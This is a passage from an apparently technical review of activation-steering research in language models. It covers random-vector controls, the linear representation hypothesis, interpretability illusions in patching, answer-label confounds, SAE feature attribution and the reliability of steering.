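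Drawing more random vectors also reveals rare effects. If one direction in 20 changed the behaviour, a sample of five would miss all such directions 77 per cent of the time, no matter how many outputs the experimenter collected for each. But more random vectors can't make up for too few test items, because the tested vector's own effect would still be uncertain.

### Controls at 109 operating points

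Luo and colleagues studied one vector in depth. *How Far Can You Steer?*, from November 2026, uses fewer draws but covers 109 combinations of model, behaviour, direction and strength, across seven behaviours and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The strengths were chosen to keep accuracy losses on three benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.

The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, when there were two possible answers. Each vector had 20 random controls of each kind. To match the KL divergence, the experimenter used 48 prompts about the other six behaviours and accepted a difference of up to 10 per cent.

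| Control | Mean gain of control | Settings where the steering vector beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Isotropic, equal KL | 0.003 | 84% |
| Same pairs, signs flipped | 0.001 | 72% |

The mean gains near zero can hide large individual effects. Flipped-sign vectors point towards the tested direction about as often as away from it, so their effects cancel in an average even if each is large. The effects of general disturbance can also cancel, because the study steers each behaviour both up and down. If any push raised a score, as isotropic vectors did in the sycophancy test, the increase would count as a gain when steering up and a loss when steering down.

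The percentiles preserve the spread and distinguish the controls much better. Both isotropic controls use the same kind of random direction, so the fall from 96 to 84 per cent shows how much the choice of dose matters. Matching the KL divergence made the control harder to beat in all four models, although the comparison is less certain in Mistral, where 18 per cent of the attempts to match it failed. The flipped-sign control was the hardest to beat overall, and in Llama 3.1 the steering vector beat it in only 53 per cent of settings. Some of those controls probably did well because they resembled the vector under test, given the overlap that Luo and colleagues measured.

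With 20 draws, no single setting can have a p-value below 1/21, or 0.048, so the study rightly treats the percentiles as descriptive. Together, the settings give strong evidence that steering vectors outperform isotropic noise, since a vector no better than its controls would rank first among 21 only about 5 per cent of the time. But the layer and strength were chosen to suit the steering vector, and the controls had to use the same layer. Testing on new data removes the benefit of a lucky choice, but the steering vector still has the advantage of being tested at a layer that suits it and may not suit the controls.

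### A random vector that changes stories

A random vector had a clear effect in the October 2026 study by Jung and colleagues. They trained a linear probe on OLMo-3.1-32B to predict whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters or the social order. They then steered along the probe's direction at every token while the model wrote 100 stories per condition. Their control was a single random vector of the same length, perpendicular to the probe's direction. The table gives the change in the average share of these events, in percentage points. Steering strength is in standard deviations of the hidden states along the probe's direction.

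| Strength | Towards social events | Away from social events | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

The random vector's effect was between a quarter and two fifths the size of the intended effects, which is enough to change which direction of steering looks stronger. Steering at strength 16 seems to suppress social events more easily than it promotes them when compared with unsteered stories, but compared with stories under the random vector, promotion has the larger effect (+23.7 points, against −17.8 for suppression).

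Whether the random vector is the right baseline depends on why it lowered the share. If any vector of this length would have the same effect, that effect should be subtracted from both results, but if this particular vector happened to affect social events, subtracting its effect adds an error. Testing one vector can't show which is true. The 95 per cent confidence interval at strength 16, from −11.2 to −1.9 points, covers only the variation between stories, not between random vectors. Using the same vector at both strengths doesn't help either. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction is a limited control.

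This result is compatible with the near-zero means at the 109 operating points, because those means average over more than 2,000 random vectors, many of which could have had sizeable effects in opposite directions. A small push from steering also has many more chances to influence later text in a story of roughly 1,200 tokens than when the model is scored on a choice between two answers.

The pilot experiment showed the problem of general damage more clearly. When Jung and colleagues steered Gemma-4-31B at strength 16, all the stories degenerated, whether they steered towards social events or away from them. Stories with no recognisable events counted as having a social share of zero, so the average share fell by 23.7 points in both cases. Someone who had steered only away from social events, without checking the text, would have mistaken this fall for successful steering.

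### What to report about a random control

A report that random vectors of equal norm had no effect leaves out most of what a reader needs. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) used such a control for a vector that makes Gemma-2-9B explain things by analogy. The vector raised a combined quality score from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors left it at about 3.22. The description of the control doesn't give the number of random vectors or the spread of their scores, so readers can't tell whether any of them came close to 3.94.

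A report should first state how the control vectors were drawn, because isotropic, main-subspace and flipped-sign vectors test different claims. It should then describe how the dose was matched, including what the experimenter equalised, on which text, and how exactly. For projections, it should also give the size of the edits. Eftekharizadeh measured edit sizes and found an imbalance that weakened the only result to pass that study's test.

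The number of random vectors and the effect of each one matter more than the mean effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* reports that, with the original answer encoding, subtracting any one of its five random vectors gave a standardised effect between 4.84 and 5.06. Those figures are averages over several models and concepts, so results from a single scenario would probably vary more. Researchers should also state whether a confidence interval covers the choice of vector, the choice of test items, or both.

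If a study builds its controls from the same data as the tested vector, its report should include the distribution of cosines between the controls and that vector. This takes one line of linear algebra and no further model runs. The report should also say whether the experimenter searched for the best layer and strength separately for the controls, and give results for both signs along with a check that the text still makes sense. If the tested vector fails, the report should state how strong an effect the test could have detected, which the experimenter can measure by including vectors of known quality in the test.

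## One vector that steers towards four tasks: what a successful intervention leaves open

A steering vector can outperform every random control without being the model's representation of the behaviour it produces. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) describes a single learned direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks. The task depends only on the vector's strength, and each of four strengths produces one task and not the other three. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, and found that their sum steers towards a third, unrelated task.

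Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, raising the likelihood of example replies while a KL penalty limited other changes. In the negative sentiment task, the model gets a request such as "Write a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop", and another language model judges whether the reply is negative.

### What the hypothesis claims

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in the space of its hidden states. Hewitt tests two precise claims, taken from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents several features at once by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that a stronger or more certain feature has a longer vector. In symbols,

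$$h = \sum_k f_k\,\phi_k,$$

where $\phi_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ and $f_k$ its intensity. If a text is probably about Monday but the reference is ambiguous, the Monday feature should have a smaller $f_k$.

The first experiment contradicts the idea that a longer vector in the same direction produces more of the same task. The second contradicts the idea that adding two vectors produces a mixture of their tasks.

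Both conclusions assume that a vector which steers towards a task is the model's feature for that task. Without this assumption, a model that satisfies the hypothesis exactly could produce the same results. Suppose it has perpendicular feature directions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ for two tasks, and an experimenter adds $\alpha(\phi_1 + \phi_2)$, which gives both features an intensity of $\alpha$. A later layer scores the tasks as

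$$s_1 = \min(\alpha, 1), \qquad s_2 = \max(0, \alpha - 2),$$

and the model performs whichever task scores higher. At $\alpha = 1$ the scores are 1 and 0, so it performs the first task. At $\alpha = 4$ they are 1 and 2, so it performs the second. A few neurons could compute these scores.

For an equally simple counterpart to the second experiment, let a third task have the score $3\max(0, f_1 + f_2 - 1)$. Either feature alone, at intensity 1, gives a score of 0, but both together give 3. Networks need neurons that respond to combinations like this, since the text that should follow "hot dog" differs from what should follow either word alone.

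Hewitt's results are therefore good evidence that later layers process added vectors non-linearly, but weaker evidence about how the model stores its own features. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear, but argues against relying on linearity in general. That warning applies to steering even if the model stores its features linearly, because a vector's effect at one strength doesn't determine its effect at another.

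### Optimised vectors and natural ones

One objection is that gradient descent can find vectors the model would never produce, because it searches over thousands of numbers for a vector that meets only four conditions. Hewitt argues that contrastive vectors and SAE features are no more natural. An average of high-dimensional states is an odd object too, and vectors found by gradient descent steer better with less damage to the text. Hewitt invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" in a way that avoids the counterexamples.

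Better steering doesn't make a vector more natural, though, since training rewards the right output however the vector produces it. Size is a partial criterion for naturalness. The function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested, for example, worked only when they were far longer than the natural difference between prompts. If all four of Hewitt's strengths fell within the model's natural range of variation, the case against treating intensity as scaling would be much stronger. Another useful test would be to add ordinary contrastive vectors at many strengths and count how often an unrelated task appears without being trained for. When Wu, Zhao and Chen raised the strength of their concept vectors, the effect peaked and then fell as the text degraded, which is neither simple scaling nor a switch to a new task.

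Hewitt also cites a counterexample that arose naturally. Recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences learned to store a token's position in the magnitude of a vector. This violates the idea that a vector's magnitude represents a feature's intensity, although these networks are quite unlike large language models.

The relation between vectors and behaviours is loose in the other direction as well, because many vectors can produce one behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that input-output behaviour can't single out a steering vector, even for someone with full access to the layer. To see why, let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the hidden state into a change in the logits. If $Jn = 0$ for some vector $n$, then

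$$J(v + n) = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + n$ steer identically however long $n$ is, as long as the approximation holds. On the forum LessWrong, jacob g w had already reported finding multiple vectors that activate very similar behaviours in one model.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors correspond to SAE features. If a concept's vector represents that concept, breaking it down into SAE features should reveal the feature with the matching label. Shukla tried four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B on 950 concepts. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. This could be as much a failure of the SAE as of the vectors, because labels are often wrong, an SAE may split one concept among many features, and its encoder was trained on whole hidden states, not on differences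 between them.

### Changing the output through a dormant pathway

A model can also respond correctly to an intervention for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined subspace patching, which copies the component along one direction $v$ from a run on input A into a run on input B:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

If the output changes to what A would have produced, it is tempting to conclude that the model stores the relevant variable along $v$.

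A network with three hidden units shows how this can go wrong. For an input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the network outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals $x$. Only the third unit passes the input to the output, because the first has no effect on the output and the second, which could affect it, is always zero.

If we now run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in the component along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ from a run on $x = 5$, the component changes from $1/\sqrt2$ to $5/\sqrt2$. This adds $(2, 2, 0)$, so the units become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. But the third unit still holds 1. The patch took its information about the input from the first unit and changed the output entirely through the second, which is constant in ordinary runs.

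Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and argue that it should be common inside MLP blocks. In GPT-2-small, an MLP block's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the block's output. Activations along many of these dimensions will still vary with the input.

They looked for the illusion in GPT-2-small, using sentences that mention Mary and John and stop after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". They used gradient descent to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode which name came first, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. They also found another direction for the same information and confirmed its role by tracing the mechanism, so patching doesn't always mislead. They think patches to the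 residual stream are less prone to the problem.

Steering can exploit a dormant pathway even more easily than patching. The size of a patch depends on how much the two runs differ along $v$, so patching only works if the activation along $v$ varies with the input. In steering, the experimenter chooses the strength freely. In the small network, adding $(0, 2, 0)$ also changes the output from 1 to 5, without changing the first unit.

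### The objection to calling it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to Makelov and colleagues' test, which removes the part of $v$ that cannot affect the next layer and patches along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, the original direction counts as illusory.

In the three-unit network, the unit that carries the signal fails this test. The third unit's direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, and the part of it that can affect the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along only that part raises the output from 1 to 1.8, while patching along the full direction raises it to 5. Patching along the corresponding part of the supposedly illusory direction raises the output more, to 2.6.

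However, Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remainder to unit length before patching. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the problem worse, but in this example it restores the full effect for both directions, so each patch gives an output of 5. This happens because, with only one output number, every direction has the same remainder after rescaling. The example therefore shows that the test can't distinguish the two directions, not that the rescaled version would reject the right one.

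They argue more broadly that a direction the network uses will generally have a component that doesn't affect the next layer, because nothing in training forces the direction to be perpendicular to that layer's null space. They also point out that the small network can be described as computing $x - x + x$. The component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ contributes $+x$ to the output, the component along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt2$ contributes $-x$, and the third unit contributes $+x$. On this description, the patch changes one of two real pathways that normally cancel.

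Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this description but find it implausible that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a pair. Outputs alone can't show which description is correct, because both predict the same output for every input and patch. Under either description, the patch doesn't show that the direction has any net effect in an ordinary run.

A simpler criticism is that the GPT-2 experiment is weak evidence that the illusion makes patches look successful in practice, although the illusion is certainly possible. Patching the directions in MLP layers produced the intended name in only 0.0 to 4.2 per cent of cases, while the unpatched model solves the task 91.6 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on how far the logits moved. Wu and colleagues regard a 4 per cent success rate as a failure to find any relevant structure, and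 report a rate of about 85 per cent in their own study of a larger model.

### A vector for the letter C

Sometimes the pathway is real but carries something other than the intended concept. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested this with NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. The researchers built contrastive vectors from multiple-choice prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector from taboo to expected might encode social norms, but it might just as well encode the switch from answer "A" to answer "C".

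To find out, they kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. The table shows how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the target relative to the alternative, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three pairs of labels. The middle column gives the increase for the letters that the target and the alternative had when the vector was built, and the last column gives it for the letters that have those meanings after the reassignment.

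| Meaning of A / B / C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The effect of random vectors of equal length has already been subtracted from these figures, so the steering vectors easily outperformed that control. But under two of the five new assignments, the steering vectors pushed the models away from the intended meaning.

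The vectors could also have encoded an option's place in the list. When the researchers shuffled the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers, the effect followed the option's label more than its row in every model. A vector built with "C" also steered models towards "Z" and "3", though less strongly, so its effect wasn't limited to one token.

The vectors came from the hidden state just before the answer, after the model had read the options. Vectors taken from the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, had almost no effect on labels (0.004 compared with 0.218, now measured in probability). The researchers then used gradients to find the directions to which the answer labels were most sensitive. The component of each vector along these directions held 15.4 per cent of its squared length but kept 96.3 per cent of the effect, while the rest of the vector kept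 1.0 per cent. Removing the label component did not reveal a stronger effect on meaning.

The pattern has exceptions. In the test with shuffled rows, the effect on meaning was larger than the effect on the label for Qwen2.5-7B. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the effect on the label was larger for the models as a group, but the effect on meaning was again larger for Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, OK or good, the effect on meaning was larger under all five new assignments.

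The choice of layer may explain part of that last result. The researchers steered at about three quarters of each model's depth on NormBank, but at middle layers on Social Chemistry. When they steered halfway through the models on NormBank, the label lost its advantage over the meaning. Experimenters who want to steer meaning should probably avoid late layers and states that already encode the answer options.

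Free text has no answer letters, so it provides another check. The researchers tested published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector shifted multiple-choice answers strongly towards the refusing option but did not increase refusal in written replies. The sycophancy vector made written replies more sycophantic but did not raise the multiple-choice score. Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss a real effect as well as suggest a false one.

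### Scores that select features, and effects that follow

Researchers usually choose SAE features whose activations closely track a behaviour, then intervene on them, assuming that the tracking predicts the effect. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo, Li and Chen measured how often this assumption holds.

They give an example in which it fails completely. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates that are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate correlates perfectly with the output, but editing it doesn't change the output. We can't tell from ordinary text alone which coordinate the output depends on.

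The model's gradients can reveal it. If $F(h)$ is the log-probability of a particular answer and $\Delta(h)$ is the planned edit, the expected effect of a small edit is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)\right].$$

Guo and colleagues call this quantity the intervention attribution. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt. They compared it with the effect implied by a linear probe, which fits the output to the feature's score across prompts. They tested SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as recalling capitals and doing simple arithmetic.

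For features chosen by a standard importance test, the attribution was typically 2.8 to 4.6 per cent of the effect implied by the probe. The effect of actually steering with small steps matched the attribution almost exactly. When the researchers set single features to zero, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, while the probe predicted it in 17 to 35 per cent.

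The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because of how the researchers scored it. It read only the prompt's last token, so it predicted zero change for any feature that was active only on earlier tokens, and the researchers counted every zero as wrong. Probes that averaged over positions detected most of these features but still overestimated the effects.

The difference also affected which features a researcher would pick. In 28 comparisons across the four models, the attribution identified the feature with the largest steering effect 16 times, the importance test 3 times and the probe once. The push in each comparison was as large as the feature's highest recorded activation.

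In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature ranked first on the importance test barely changed this probability, but zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

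The attribution also has limits, because the gradient describes only the first small step. At five times a feature's highest activation, the real effect per unit of push differed from the predicted one by more than half for most features, and Anthropic steered Claude at 5 to 10 times the highest activation. A vector like Hewitt's, whose effect changes from one task to another as the strength rises, is an extreme case of the same problem. Like Arad and colleagues' output score, the method also suits concepts that a single token can express. A large effect on one answer doesn't mean that the feature represents the concept in its label.

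### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector that has the intended effect on average can still have the opposite effect on many individual inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that reliability depends heavily on the behaviour, and that some behaviours can hardly be steered. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the reason in the hidden states. Braun built contrastive vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs of answers for each, and tested them on 500 other prompts.

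For each test prompt, Braun measured how much steering changed the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour relative to the logit of the answer that doesn't. The share of prompts with a negative change measures how often steering goes the wrong way. The average change can be positive even when many prompts move the wrong way. If the changes were normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, 16 per cent of prompts would do so. With a mean of 0.5 and the same standard deviation, 31 per cent would.

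Behaviours whose individual answer pairs pointed in similar directions had larger average effects and fewer reversals. Part of the difference in effect size may come from the dose. If $d_i$ is the difference between the hidden states for pair $i$ and $s$ is their average, the steering vector's length is

$$\|s\| = \operatorname{mean}_i\left(\|d_i\| \cos\theta_i\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $d_i$ and $s$. If every difference has length 10 and a cosine of 0.6 with the average, the vector has length 6. With cosines of 0.3, it has length 3, so the same multiplier gives half the push. The dose can't explain the reversals so easily, because a small push in a given direction moves each answer the same way whatever its length. Reversals depend on how differently the model responds to that direction from one prompt to the next.

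Separation between the two kinds of answer also predicted reliability. Braun projected the hidden states onto the steering direction and divided the distance between the two group means by their typical spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}.$$

Behaviours with a high $d'$ were easier to steer. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the two groups often overlapped along the steering direction.

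Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation but don't establish it. In Braun's example of a hard-to-steer behaviour, trained classifiers found directions that separated the two groups almost completely. This is weak evidence that a good linear direction exists and that averaging misses it, because the classifiers had trained on the same 1,000 states that Braun then projected, and in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can nearly always separate 1,000 points however one labels them. Testing the classifiers on new states, and then steering along their directions, would be more informative.

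Changing the training prompts did not make steering reliable. Braun compared seven prompt formats, some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged the behaviour. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well overall. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard with the others, so reliability seems to depend more on the behaviour than on how the training prompts are worded.
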